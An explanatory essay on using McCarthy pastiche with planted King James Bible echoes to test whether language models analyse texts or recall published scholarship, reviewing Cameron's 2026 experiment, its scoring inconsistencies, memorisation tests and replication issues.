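# Testing whether language models analyse a text or recall scholarship about it, using pastiche with planted echoes

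## What the test is meant to tell apart

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can often name the older text behind a line of fiction. The phrase "the breath of God was his breath yet" appears near the end of *The Road* (2006), Cormac McCarthy's novel about a father and son crossing a ruined America. A model given that phrase may well cite Genesis 2:7, in which God forms man out of dust and breathes life into his nostrils. That answer is correct by the standards of literary scholarship. *'The Order in the Horse's Heart'* (Cameron, 2026) records that the critic Robert Alter drew the same connection in 2010, in a book on American prose and the King James Bible (KJV), the English translation of 1611.

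But the model's training data may have included Alter's book, or reviews, lecture notes and student essays that repeat its reading. The model could name the same verse by comparing McCarthy's sentence with Genesis or by repeating Alter, so its answer doesn't show which it did. One way to tell is to write new passages in McCarthy's style, rework a Bible verse in some of them, and see whether the model still identifies the verse. A new passage in a known author's style is called a pastiche, and an echo that the test-maker puts there on purpose is called a planted echo.

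### Quotation, paraphrase, allusion and echo

Scholars have several terms for what the model found in *The Road*, and not all of them use the terms the same way. *Retrieving Biblical Intertextual References in Karen Blixen's Seven Gothic Tales* (Kovács, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) uses three: quotation, paraphrase and allusion. A quotation reproduces distinctive wording, sometimes with small changes. McCarthy's *Blood Meridian*, for example, has "horsemen riding upon horses, all of them desirable young men", which is Ezekiel 23:12 word for word. A paraphrase keeps the content of a particular passage but not its wording, so "God shaped the first man out of mud and gave him air" would paraphrase Genesis 2:7. An allusion evokes a passage, event or figure less directly. The herd of swine in McCarthy's *Outer Dark*, for instance, recalls the pigs into which Jesus sends a crowd of demons in the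 Gospels.

"Echo" is a looser term. The New Testament scholar Richard Hays, interviewed in the Theopolis Institute's *Navigating and Celebrating the Complexity of Scripture* (2017), used it for cases where a later text draws on significant words or images from an earlier one without saying so. In Mark's Gospel, for example, Jesus curses a fig tree that has leaves but no figs. Hays hears an echo of Jeremiah 8:13, where God looks for figs in Israel and finds none.

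A test needs a tighter definition of an echo, because the tester has to know beforehand which answer is right. Here, an echo is wording, syntax or imagery in one text that reworks an identifiable passage of another. For example, a speaker in McCarthy's *Stella Maris* lists language, art and mathematics and adds that "the greatest of these I take it is mathematics". The line reworks 1 Corinthians 13:13, which lists faith, hope and charity and calls charity the greatest.

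The definition should include syntax because some echoes share little else with their source. William Empson's refrain "The waste remains, the waste remains and kills" recalls Tennyson's "the woods decay, the woods decay and fall", though the two lines share only the words "the" and "and". *Networks of Intertextual Allusion in Luke's Gospel*, a conference paper, takes this example from the critic John Hollander. It also describes a computer search of ancient Jewish literature that required two to six shared words. The search returned many false matches and missed many allusions that scholars commonly accept.

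An echo is more overt when it keeps more of its source's distinctive wording and structure, and overt echoes are much easier to find. When Kovács and colleagues ran a plain word-matching program on Blixen's tales, the right verse was among its top ten results for all 26 quotations but for only 11% of the allusions. Part of this gap comes from their method, since they sorted the references into types by counting shared words. Studies also define these types differently. In *Loci Similes*, a collection of Latin borrowings for testing software, Schelb, Wittweiler and colleagues (2026) count a pair of passages as a verbatim reference if two dictionary words recur close together in any order. St Jerome's "Haesit uox faucibus" therefore counts as a verbatim reference to Virgil's "uox faucibus haesit" (the voice stuck in the throat).

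### What a model keeps from its training

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, its training data. Training adjusts the model's millions or billions of internal numbers, its weights, to improve these predictions. Outsiders seldom know exactly what the training data contained. Kovács and colleagues could not establish whether Blixen's tales or the Danish Bibles were in the training data of the models they used. Werner and Reiter, in *Between Woolf and Homer*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to connect Virginia Woolf's *Mrs. Dalloway* with the *Odyssey*, and had to assume that its training data included both books and probably the criticism that links them.

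A model has memorised a text when its weights hold that text in some form. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, separates this from extraction, in which the model outputs the text. Researchers usually infer memorisation from extraction, and the accepted minimum is a match of 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because a shorter match may be a common phrase or may have come from the prompt. Cooper and colleagues extracted the whole first Harry Potter novel, nearly verbatim, from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) recovered near-verbatim stretches of books from commercial systems, using a sample of fourteen. A book's fame seems to matter a good deal. In *OWL* (2025), a study of what models recall of world literature, models did well on *Alice in Wonderland* and *Of Mice and Men* and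 scored close to zero on less prominent works.

None of these measurements covers what a model remembers of a critic's work. An echo may be only five or six words long, far below the 37-word threshold. A model can also have learned the claim that *The Road* reworks Genesis without being able to reproduce a sentence of Alter's.

A test is contaminated when the training data contains its items or material that gives away their answers. Alter's chapter gives away the answer for the line from *The Road*, but the full texts of the novel and the KJV do not, since the model would still have to connect them.

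### Four routes to one verse

Cameron lists three ways a model might arrive at a biblical source: inferring it from the two texts, recalling a scholar's identification, or drawing on a connection so common in the culture that it needs neither. For designing a test, it helps to divide the possibilities into four. This division is based on reasoning, and no experiment has shown that models work in four separate ways.

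Take an invented passage in McCarthy's manner:

> The old man tore the heel off the loaf and cast it on the brown water and watched it go. You'll find it after many days, he said. In some fish.

This reworks Ecclesiastes 11:1, "Cast thy bread upon the waters: for thou shalt find it after many days", and spoils the promise. Suppose the passage came from a famous novel and critics had written about it.

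A model could then name Ecclesiastes by **scholarship recall**, with little need to analyse the mention of bread, because its training data included commentary on this passage.

The model could also reach the right answer by **author association**. The short declaratives and missing quotation marks suggest McCarthy, McCarthy suggests the KJV, and bread on a river suggests one of the better-known verses. *Looking for the Inner Music* (2025), a study of how models handle literary style, argues that a model can name a text's author correctly only if it has memorised text and author together or can match the text to a profile of the author's style. A good pastiche fits that profile, so a model can match it in the same way. Guessing from the author's habits is also more likely to succeed than the size of the Bible suggests. The Danish Bible that Kovács and colleagues searched has 31,170 verses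 in 66 books, yet 71 of the 189 references in their Blixen collection are to Matthew.

In **source recognition**, the model matches words in the text, such as "cast", "water" and "find it after many days", to a verse it has memorised. It then names the verse and does nothing more.

In **cross-textual analysis**, the model compares the passage with the verse and works out what has changed and what effect the change has. Ecclesiastes promises the generous a return. In the passage, the return goes to a fish, and advice to trust in providence becomes a sour joke about it. Similarly, when the Latinists who checked new candidate borrowings for Schelb and colleagues decided whether a borrowing was real, they gave most weight to whether the phrase brings in meaning from its source that a reader could not get from the new passage alone.

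Now let the same passage be a pastiche from this morning, and add a companion with no echo in it, in which the old man eats his bread standing up and watches the trucks go by. The routes make different predictions:

| Route | Famous passage with commentary | New pastiche with the echo | New pastiche with no echo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholarship recall | Names the verse, perhaps in a critic's terms | Has nothing to recall | Has nothing to recall |
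| Author association | Guesses the Bible, and may hit the verse if it is a well-known one | Makes the same guess | Makes the same guess, wrongly |
| Source recognition | Names the verse if enough wording survives | Names it equally well | Names nothing |
| Cross-textual analysis | Names the verse and explains the change | Does both equally well | Compares, and reports no source |

A model can find the echo in the famous passage by any of these routes, so a high score on famous passages is little evidence of which one it used. Source recognition and cross-textual analysis find the same echoes in every passage and differ only in how the model can describe the change. A single answer may also draw on more than one route. For example, the model could use the style to narrow the source to the KJV, then recognise the words.

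### What a planted echo rules out

A newly written pastiche has no published commentary, so a model that finds the echo planted in it did not get the answer by recalling scholarship about the passage. Because the tester planted the echo, they also know the right answer without relying on any critic.

With real passages, even obscure ones, we cannot be sure that a model was not trained on scholarship about them. Cameron sorted McCarthy's allusions into those with published discussion and those for which a search found none, but conceded that some in the second group may be well known to scholars from works the search could not reach. A model may have been trained on those works.

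Pastiche does not rule out the other three routes. It keeps the author's style, so author association works as well as before. The planted wording comes from a book that the model has very probably memorised, so recognising the source may be enough to detect the echo. Cameron, who planted KJV echoes in imitation McCarthy, wrote that any detection of them is "necessarily cross-textual analysis", but the design can't establish this without further control passages and prompts.

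Recalled scholarship can also help a model in a smaller way, even though the new passage has no commentary of its own. There are centuries of commentary on the verse it echoes and on other writers' uses of that verse. A model that has read a footnote on another novelist's bread and water has had help in interpreting the old man and his loaf.

### Who needs the answer

A scholar who wants a model to find allusions that nobody has written about can't rely on its recall of scholarship. Two studies suggest that there are such allusions to find. Cameron's search of McCarthy's twelve novels catalogued 349 allusions, and for 234 of them it found no published discussion. Kovács and colleagues gave a literary scholar 30 of their best system's apparent mistakes, and the scholar accepted seven as genuine references missing from the edition's commentary.

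But somebody had to read the other 23 too, and models can be too willing to find connections. When Werner and Reiter gave GPT-4o expert guidance on Woolf's methods, 90% of its analyses claimed that she was transforming a classical source. Biblical scholars have the same worry, and *Can AI Detect Intertextuality?* tested Anthropic's Claude Opus on spurious connections as well as confirmed and potential ones. Checking by hand also becomes impractical as the number of results grows. Duan (2025), in *Quantitative Intertextuality from the Digital Humanities Perspective*, cites a 2024 study that identified 14 million pairs of related texts. Anyone facing a list like that wants to know in advance how far to trust the method, and a good record on documented allusions is a poor guide if the model found them because it had read the scholarship about them.

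Of the 1,490 borrowings in the Latin collection of Schelb and colleagues, 1,489 already appear in published scholarship. This lets anyone check the entries, but it also makes a model's score on them hard to interpret if its training data included the commentaries. A high score could reflect skill with Latin or familiarity with the commentaries, and only the skill would help with a newly edited text that has no commentary.

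### Where general definitions of reasoning fit badly

Evaluators in other fields have faced the same ambiguity. *Measuring AI Reasoning*, a guide for researchers by Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), distinguishes memorisation, comprehension and reasoning. Memorisation is the ability to reproduce a previously seen string of tokens with "near token-exact fidelity", and it usually fails when the wording changes by more than a little. Comprehension lies between memorisation and reasoning, and covers learned associations that survive paraphrase and need no step-by-step search. Reasoning is a search in which the system moves from the concepts in the question to those in the answer through intermediate concepts, choosing each step and deciding when to stop based on what it has found so far.

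Scholarship recall mostly falls outside the guide's definition of memorisation. A model that has learned from twenty essays on *The Road* can report the link to Genesis in words that none of them used, and under the guide's terms that is comprehension. A tester could therefore rule out memorisation in the guide's sense, by showing that the model cannot reproduce a line of Alter, without ruling out the scholarship recall that the test was meant to exclude.

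Reasoning is also an awkward fit. A practised reader of the KJV recognises Ecclesiastes in the old man's loaf at once, with almost no search, and a model that did the same would again count as comprehending, however subtle the echo. Cross-textual analysis looks more like search, since the model has to keep two texts in view and work out how they relate, but it has no obvious stopping test. Nothing determines when an interpretation of the fish is complete, and the seven extra references in Blixen suggest that even a careful edition's list of correct sources can still be added to.

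The guide's account of contamination applies better here. It separates dataset contamination, where the test examples or near copies of them are in the training data, from task contamination, where the model has trained on many examples of the same kind of task. A model trained on 10,000 school mathematics problems, for example, may solve the next one by repeating a learned pattern. A fresh pastiche removes dataset contamination but leaves task contamination, because models have presumably been trained on many notes that tie a line of fiction to a Bible verse.

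Nwadike and colleagues want evaluators to examine a model's intermediate steps as well as its final answer, and to check that the answer depended on those steps. A model's account of how a passage alters its source is such a step, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model could recognise the verse first and compose the comparison afterwards. They propose changing a step that should matter and seeing whether the answer changes. The literary equivalent would be to rewrite the ending so that the old man does get his bread back, and see whether the model's account of the echo changes.

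## The 2026 Cormac McCarthy experiment

Ewan Cameron, who works in actuarial mathematics and statistics at Heriot-Watt University, ran his planted-echo test as a check on a larger project. His April 2026 paper mostly describes a pipeline of programs and language models that searches McCarthy's twelve novels for reworkings of the King James Bible. He hopes that later studies can use its measured error rates to correct allusion counts for other authors. Those rates would be too low for less-studied authors if the models had found McCarthy's allusions by recalling scholarship about him.

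### The pipeline

One of the pipeline's two main ways of finding candidates starts from rare words. A program searches McCarthy and the KJV for words and phrases, such as "raiment" and "smote", that occur in no more than 15 of about 800 other books. When a novel and the Bible use the same rare word in a similar sense, the program sends about 1,000 words from each to a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku judges the pair without being told which word triggered the match. It found no connection in about 87% of some 16,000 pairs. The pairs it rated strong or moderate went to a larger model, GPT-5.4, for closer analysis.

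The other method does not rely on rare words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads McCarthy's prose without being given the text of the Bible, flags whatever sounds scriptural and names the likely verse. A second call to Sonnet then checks the passage against that verse. This can catch a line like "the last and the first suffer equally" in *Suttree*, which reworks Mark 10:31 in ordinary words. As a cross-check on both methods, Gemini 3.1 Pro reads each novel together with about half of the KJV at a time.

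The 349 allusions in Cameron's catalogue are textual, meaning that they share phrasing, vocabulary or cadence with the Bible. Critics had already documented 115 of them, and the pipeline recovered 62 of these, or 54%. It did better where more of the wording survives, finding six of the eight documented direct quotations but only three of the ten cases in which McCarthy had transformed a biblical image.

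Cameron then examined the misses to find where the pipeline had failed. In about 94% of cases, the word-matching stage had never paired the McCarthy passage with any part of the Bible. For example, "All this detritus slid from the city on the hill", in *Suttree*, mocks the city set on a hill in Matthew 5:14, but "city" and "hill" are too common to trigger a match. In the remaining 6%, a model saw the McCarthy passage paired with the wrong part of the Bible. Cameron found no case in which a model saw the right pair and rejected it. He concludes that the mechanical search limits the pipeline and that the models' literary judgement is sound.

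That conclusion holds for models that see both passages side by side. But according to the paper, Sonnet also read every passage in the novels without a Bible, and Gemini read every novel alongside the KJV. Neither found the missed allusions. The audit also covers only misses, so it doesn't measure how often the models accept a connection that isn't there. Cameron examines six of the 234 undocumented allusions in detail and grants that three of those are debatable. In one of the three, the pipeline traced a scene in *Child of God* where the ground swallows a team of mules to Numbers 16, where the earth swallows the rebel Korah and his followers. Cameron admits that a reader could dismiss the match as generic imagery.

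In the planted-echo experiment, Cameron showed the models only the passage, so they had to supply the verse from memory. A model in the side-by-side review is given the verse and only has to judge whether the novel reworks it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about Sonnet's reading without a Bible, which is the most similar step in the pipeline, than about the review.

### Thirteen passages and one prompt

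Cameron used thirteen short passages. Three, the attested items, are real McCarthy passages whose echoes critics have documented. The first, from *The Road*, includes the line "the clocks stopped at 1:17", which critics have connected to Revelation 1:17, where John falls as if dead before a vision of Christ. The second, a speech in *Blood Meridian* about the dust of the earth, draws on Genesis 2:7 and on Mark 4:10–13, where Jesus tells his disciples why he teaches in parables. The third is a description from *Outer Dark* that relates to the novel's title, which echoes the "outer darkness" that appears three times in Matthew's Gospel.

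Three more are unattested items, real passages in which the pipeline had found an echo that Cameron could not find in the scholarship:

- A line in *The Orchard Keeper*, "no olive branch but hard coin", plays on the olive leaf that the dove brings back to Noah in Genesis 8:11.
- In *All the Pretty Horses*, John Grady dreams of writing that has weathered off some stones and of an order in the horse's heart that no rain can erase. Cameron, who took his paper's title from this dream, connects it to Jeremiah 31:33, where God promises to write his law in people's hearts, and to 2 Corinthians 3:3.
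- In *Suttree*, a man howls "He give out the loaves and the fishes" and then "Therefore ast not what shall I put on". This joins the feeding of the five thousand (Matthew 14:19) to the advice in Matthew 6:25 not to worry about clothes.

This way of choosing unattested items favours the models. The pipeline used GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini models to find all three echoes, and Cameron then tested close relatives of those models on them. The pipeline also supplied the answers he counted as correct. Critics, by contrast, had picked out the attested echoes whether or not a model could find them.

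A different language model, which Cameron doesn't name, wrote the four synthetic items minutes before the test. They imitate McCarthy's long chains of "and", his clipped dialogue without quotation marks and his archaic words, and each contains a planted echo:

- grass, flesh and the flower of the field, from Isaiah 40:6 and its parallels in 1 Peter 1:24 and Psalm 103:15–16;
- the falling sparrow and the numbered hairs of the head, from Matthew 10:29–30;
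- rivers that run into the sea and nothing new under the sun, from Ecclesiastes 1:7 and 1:9;
- man's short and troubled life, from Job 14:1–2.

The last three passages are null items, McCarthy pastiche with no biblical echo. They describe a river crossing, a truck on a gravel road and the inside of a house.

Cameron gave the passages to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview), OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Using the same prompt for all three, he asked them to identify any literary or biblical allusions, quotations or intertextual echoes, and to answer "uncertain" or "no allusion" rather than make something up. The prompt did not mention McCarthy or the KJV. Cameron set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choice, to 0, the lowest value. He ran each passage once per model, which produced 39 scored answers.

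The paper refers readers to a code repository for the full passages, prompts and raw answers, but it gives no address, and no public copy seems to exist as of early December 2026. This matters most for the synthetic items, because nobody else can check how much of each verse's wording the pastiche kept. For the Job passage, the paper quotes "of few days and full of trouble" and "cometh forth like a flower", which match the KJV apart from a comma. If the pastiche used these phrases whole, the echo was very overt, like those that plain word matching reliably found in the Blixen study by Kovács and colleagues.

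### What the models answered

Cameron scored an answer as a hit if it named the intended source, as hedged if it named the source but called it uncertain or declined to claim a definite allusion, and as a miss if it didn't mention the source. On null items, an allusion claimed without hedging counted as a false positive.

| Passage | Expected source | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
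| **Attested** | | | | |
| *The Road*, clocks at 1:17 | Revelation 1:17 | Hedged | Miss | Miss |
| *Blood Meridian*, dust of the earth | Genesis 2:7; Mark 4:10–13 | Hit | Hit | Hit |
| *Outer Dark*, title description | Matthew 8:12, 22:13, 25:30 | Hit | Hit | Hedged |
| **Unattested** | | | | |
| *The Orchard Keeper*, olive branch | Genesis 8:11 | Hit | Hit | Partial miss |
| *All the Pretty Horses*, dream | Jeremiah 31:33; 2 Corinthians 3:3 | Hit | Hit | Hedged |
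| *Suttree*, loaves and fishes | Matthew 14:19, 6:25 | Hit | Hit | Hit |
| **Synthetic** | | | | |
| Grass and flower of the field | Isaiah 40:6; 1 Peter 1:24; Psalm 103:15–16 | Hit | Hit | Hit |
| Sparrow and numbered hairs | Matthew 10:29–30 | Hit | Hit | Hit |
| Rivers and the sea | Ecclesiastes 1:7, 1:9 | Hit | Hit | Hit |
| Few days, full of trouble | Job 14:1–2 | Hit | Hit | Hit |
| **Null** | | | | |
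| River crossing | None | No claim | No claim | No claim |
| Truck on a gravel road | None | No claim | Hedged claim | No claim |
| Domestic interior | None | No claim | No claim | No claim |

The models got all twelve synthetic answers right, and they can't have done so by scholarship recall.

The sparrow passage draws on Matthew, where God notices when a single sparrow falls, but the hairs he has numbered belong to the people Jesus is talking to. The next verse tells them that they are worth more than many sparrows. In the pastiche, the numbered hairs belong to the sparrows. GPT-5 wrote that the phrase had moved from humans to sparrows, and Sonnet called the passage an "ironic inversion" of the Bible's reassurance. These answers are the experiment's best sign of cross-textual analysis, because a model can't describe such a change without relating the passage to the verse. Cameron's appendix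 gives no other example of a model describing a planted change, but the prompt asked only for the allusions themselves, so the models may have been able to say more about the other three.

Google's recitation filter, which stops a model from reproducing existing text too closely, blocked Gemini's first answer on the grass passage. Cameron ran the passage again, telling Gemini to paraphrase, and this time it named all three sources. He takes the block as indirect confirmation that Gemini had recognised the verse. That is plausible, but the filter reacts to what a model is about to quote, and a model can quote a verse without comparing it with anything. Because of the block, one of the twelve hits came from a second run with a different prompt.

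The models did worst on the 1:17 passage. Cameron writes in the body of the paper that all three missed it, but his item-by-item table lists Gemini's answer as a hedge, which by his definition means that it named Revelation 1:17. He thinks the models failed because the passage shares only a number with the verse, not any words, and leading models don't spontaneously read a number as a citation. Gemini's answer is an exception unless it was repeating a critic, and there is no way to tell without the raw output.

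The null items produced at most one false positive. GPT-5 tentatively suggested Ecclesiastes 1:4 and 1:11 as sources for one of them, apparently the truck on the gravel road. Cameron counts this as one hedged false positive in his summary, but his definition covers only unhedged claims, which would make the total zero. All three models commented on the McCarthy-like style of the null passages without confidently claiming a biblical source, which is evidence against author association. This is a weak test, however, because it rests on nine answers about three plain scenes that contain little a model could mistake for scripture.

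The three models also differed in how cautiously they proposed sources. Gemini tended to list several possible sources for a passage and seldom hedged. GPT-5 labelled its doubtful suggestions and found the most sources besides the expected ones, including Shelley's "Ozymandias" for the dream in *All the Pretty Horses*. Sonnet was the most cautious. For the same dream, it named Jeremiah 31:33 and Hebrews 8:10 but said the wording wasn't close enough to claim a definite allusion. It missed Noah's dove in *The Orchard Keeper* because it stopped after identifying the parable of the Prodigal Son.

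These habits affect the scores. A model that lists five candidates has more chances of including the expected one, and Cameron's rule doesn't penalise the other four. Sonnet loses half a point for its caution even where it named the right verse. The rule also doesn't specify whether a model must name every expected source. Sonnet got its half point on the dream by naming one of the two, so one was evidently enough there.

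### The unattested scores

Cameron adds up the results in a summary table, counting a hit as 1, a hedged hit as 0.5 and a partial miss as 0. The totals follow from the item-by-item results for the attested and synthetic items, but not for the unattested ones.

In the item-by-item results, Gemini and GPT-5 each hit all three unattested items, for a score of 3. Sonnet had one hit, one hedged hit and one partial miss, for a score of 1.5. The summary table instead lists 2 for Gemini, 2.5 for GPT-5 and 1 for Sonnet.

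| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attested | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 6 of 9 |
| Unattested, from the item-by-item results | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 7.5 of 9 |
| Unattested, as in the summary table | 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 5.5 of 9 |
| Synthetic | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 of 12 |

Weighting hedged answers differently would not reconcile the two tables, because Gemini has three plain hits. The item-by-item results are probably correct, because elsewhere in the appendix Cameron gives Gemini 9.5 out of 10 on the passages that contain an echo, the sum of 2.5, 3 and 4. The summary table's figure would make the total 8.5.

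The difference matters to Cameron's argument. He reasons that a model recalling scholarship would do best on the attested items and worst on the synthetic ones, and that the results show the opposite. The item-by-item scores do reverse the order that recall predicts, with 100% for synthetic items, 83% for unattested and 67% for attested. In the summary table, however, the unattested score is 61%, below the attested score. The synthetic items still come first, but among McCarthy's real passages the models would have done slightly better on those that critics had discussed, as recall predicts.

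With the corrected figures, the unattested items still lead, but only because of one passage, the 1:17 item. Without it, the attested items score 5.5 out of 6, or 92%, and come out ahead whichever unattested total is right. Similar models had also already found the unattested items, so the comparison between the two groups of real passages is weak evidence either way.

### What Cameron concluded

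Cameron states his conclusion at three strengths. In the list of contributions, he writes that the experiment demonstrates that leading models "perform cross-textual analysis rather than recalling memorised scholarship". In the appendix, he claims that the synthetic items rule out contamination as a sufficient explanation. In the limitations section, he says only that the findings favour cross-textual analysis, that they rest on a small set of items and that the experiment would benefit from larger-scale replication.

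The twelve synthetic hits most directly support the claim in the appendix. The stronger claim depends partly on how Cameron set up the question. He considered only two possible mechanisms, memorised commentary and analysis of the passage against the model's "internal KJV representation", so source recognition counts as analysis.

He calls the failure on 1:17 the strongest single piece of evidence against contamination, because critics have discussed that reading so widely that a model relying on their work should have found it easily. The failure suggests that the models don't reliably retrieve a well-known reading when they see the passage, but it doesn't show whether they used criticism for the other two attested items, which they mostly got right.

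Cameron considers 39 answers enough to show a general pattern but too few for precise comparisons between models, and suggests that a larger version use 30 to 50 items of each type. He calls the prompt neutral but concedes that asking for "literary or biblical allusions" could steer models towards the Bible. A cleaner version would ask for "any intertextual echoes". He thinks the bias was small because the null items produced few false positives.

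He also notes that the score for Sonnet's answer on the dream depends on a scoring convention, and that asking what sources a passage could echo would probably reveal more of what Sonnet had noticed. The experiment used slightly older models than the pipeline did. Cameron expects the perfect synthetic score to hold for newer versions and says the test would be easy to rerun on the pipeline's own models.

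He proposes two further checks. One is to run the pipeline on books published before a supposed source could have influenced them, so that any allusion it reports to that source must be false. The other is to use authors whose notebooks record what they were reading, which gives evidence of influence that doesn't depend on critics.

### Repeating the experiment

No replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The closest later study, from Kovács and colleagues in September, had no planted echoes, and its survey of earlier work doesn't mention Cameron's.

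The experiment can no longer be repeated exactly on Anthropic's own service. The company retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, according to its *Model deprecations* page, and requests to the model now fail. GPT-5 will be available for only a few more days. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Clarification needed*, quotes a shutdown date of 11 December 2026 for the August 2025 version. Both companies now offer models several generations newer. Anthropic's include Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to endoflife.date's *openai api models*. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon, which it calls its most capable reasoning model, on 10 November, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

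Cameron's method also involves fixing the temperature at 0, which newer models don't allow. Anthropic's models from Claude 4.7 onwards reject any temperature other than the default, and the latest version of its interface has dropped the setting. Google removed such settings from Gemini 3.8 Flash. A tester would have to run each passage several times on these models to see how much the answers vary. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Cameron used in the pipeline, should still accept a temperature of 0 through older versions of the interface, and Anthropic doesn't plan to retire the model before 17 February 2027.

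Testers should also check which model answers. Since 1 December, Google has redirected requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Releasebot's copy of the release notes. If Google does the same with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a script that requests it by name could return answers from a different model. Unless Cameron's repository becomes available, anyone who repeats the experiment will also have to write new passages.

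## Choosing a source and checking what the model has memorised

The tester first chooses a source text for the new passages to echo. The model sees only the pastiche, so it must know the source well enough to recall it. If it misses an echo of a book it doesn't know, the tester learns nothing about how it compares texts. But if the model has memorised the source, finding an echo may show little more than that it recognised the text.

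### Famous verses, obscure verses and little-read books

Famous verses, like the four that Cameron planted, are safe in one respect, because any large model will have memorised them. But they are also the easiest to recognise. People quote "Cast thy bread upon the waters" in sermons, novels and books of proverbs, so a model could learn the phrase and its reference without training on Ecclesiastes itself.

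Obscure passages of a famous book are a useful middle level. Many copies of the whole KJV are online, so a model has probably been trained on even the obscure chapters repeatedly, but writers quote and discuss these far less than the famous ones. Cameron considers Ezekiel 23, the source of the horsemen in *Blood Meridian*, so obscure that even an attentive reader would probably need a concordance (an index of the Bible's words) to make the connection.

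A model may find such passages easier than a reader does, though it may have memorised some texts less well than others. In *We must hold the line*, the blogger iamawatchman asked three small models for verses from the King James Version. Claude Haiku 4.5 reproduced 93% exactly, GPT-5 Mini 68% and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 60%. On the short letter 2 John, Gemini's score fell to 31%, and it once supplied the first verse of 3 John instead. The post argues against AI sermons and gives little detail about its method, so these figures are only a rough guide.

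The main risk with a little-read book is that the model doesn't know it at all. *Memorization* (2025) tested a version of Llama 3.1 on 32 books and found a correlation of 0.5 between a book's number of ratings and how much of it the model could reconstruct. Even with a celebrated novel, a model may remember only the famous lines. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that the seven largest models it tested had memorised the same two stretches of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain famous quotations with many copies online. The tester therefore has to check whether the model has memorised the particular passage, however well known the book is.

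*Benchmarking Generative AI on Quranic Knowledge* ranked passages more systematically, sorting 200 verses of the Quran into four levels of familiarity by their perplexity, a measure of how improbable the wording is to a model. It also asked models to identify verses, and Fanar-1-9B named the right one only 15.6% of the time. Identifying a passage is closer than reciting it to what a planted-echo test requires. It makes sense to show each model the unaltered source passage first and ask where it comes from, since a model that can't place the original is unlikely to place a reworking. The prompt in *OWL* for identifying novels requires a guess even when the model is uncertain, which would stop a cautious model from withholding an answer it knows.

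Matthew, Genesis, Revelation, Luke and John account for nearly half of the 612 references to biblical books in Cameron's catalogue. Planting a verse from another book of the Bible makes a model less likely to succeed by guessing what McCarthy usually borrows.

### Prefix completion

The usual way to measure memory of a text is to show the model its opening words (the prefix) and see whether it can continue. Take 2 Chronicles 11:14, in which priests called Levites abandon "their suburbs and their possession" because King Jeroboam has expelled them from office. The test would run as follows:

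1. Show the model the first 16 of the verse's 32 words and ask it to continue word for word, with web search off.
2. Set the temperature to 0 where the model allows it.
3. Compare the continuation with the other 16 words. An exact match, ignoring capitals and punctuation, is the strictest standard. A looser one is ROUGE-L, a score for how many words the two texts share in the same order, even with gaps between them.
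4. Repeat the test on similar passages that the model cannot have seen.

A short prefix may not be enough for the model to identify the text. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) tested 56 models on 37 well-known texts, including *Hamlet* and the Bible, with prefixes of 4 to 24 tokens. Accuracy tended to level off beyond 24 tokens. The study also put each prefix into five prompts, because some models are sensitive to how a request is phrased.

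The comparison with unseen passages matters because a good language model can often guess what comes next. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested the open model OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 written after its training ended. The model matched the next ten tokens in 7.5% of the old passages and about 1.8% of the new ones, so predictability alone could account for roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation. At 50 tokens, it matched 0.74% of the old passages and almost none of the new.

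### Anand's audit of completion tests

*How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) measured how often completion tests go wrong on mathematics problems. Seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, completed problems from MATH-500, a widely used set of 500, and 60 recent problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The 30 AIME problems from 2026 appeared after all seven models, so none could have memorised them, but three may have seen the 2025 problems.

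Anand showed each model 40%, 60% or 80% of a problem's words and flagged the problem as memorised if the ROUGE-L score reached 0.75. Problems with fewer words left were flagged much more often. With 60% shown, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was flagged on 31.5% of the MATH-500 problems with eight or fewer words left and 5.5% of those with at least 25. Stock phrases explained only about a fifth of all flags. More often, the ending could be predicted from the rest of the problem, for example because it repeated a quantity already defined.

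Exact matching produced no false positives on the AIME problems when the models were given the first 40% or 60% of each problem. Given the first 80%, the models exactly completed 8.6% of the problems, and 6.2% of the 2026 problems alone. AIME problems typically end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that is left to complete.

Anand recommends leaving at least 15 words for the model to complete, showing no more than 60% of the text and preferring exact matches. Testers should also run new problems in the same style and report how often the test flags them. They can also compare models from different families, or separate lines of development. If models from other families complete the same problem almost as well, its ending was probably predictable. This check reduced the flag rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 22.6% to 11.4%, and for the five models outside its family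 to 1.6% or less.

### Applying the remedies to literature

Anand tested only mathematics, so applying this advice to literature is an inference, and some of it needs adapting. A KJV verse averages about 25 words, and showing 60% of one leaves only ten for the model to complete, so the tester should usually join two or three verses. The tester should also avoid refrains. Every verse of Psalm 136 ends "for his mercy endureth for ever", so a model that had never read the psalm could supply the ending after seeing it twice.

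New texts in the same style are easier to find for living authors. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a later novel in the series that came out after the model's training. They had to remove the new book's quotations from Poe's "The Raven", which the model had already memorised. They point out that no perfect comparison exists for the Sherlock Holmes stories, because Arthur Conan Doyle is dead. They suggest using a looser match, such as other new mysteries, and acknowledging that the match is imperfect.

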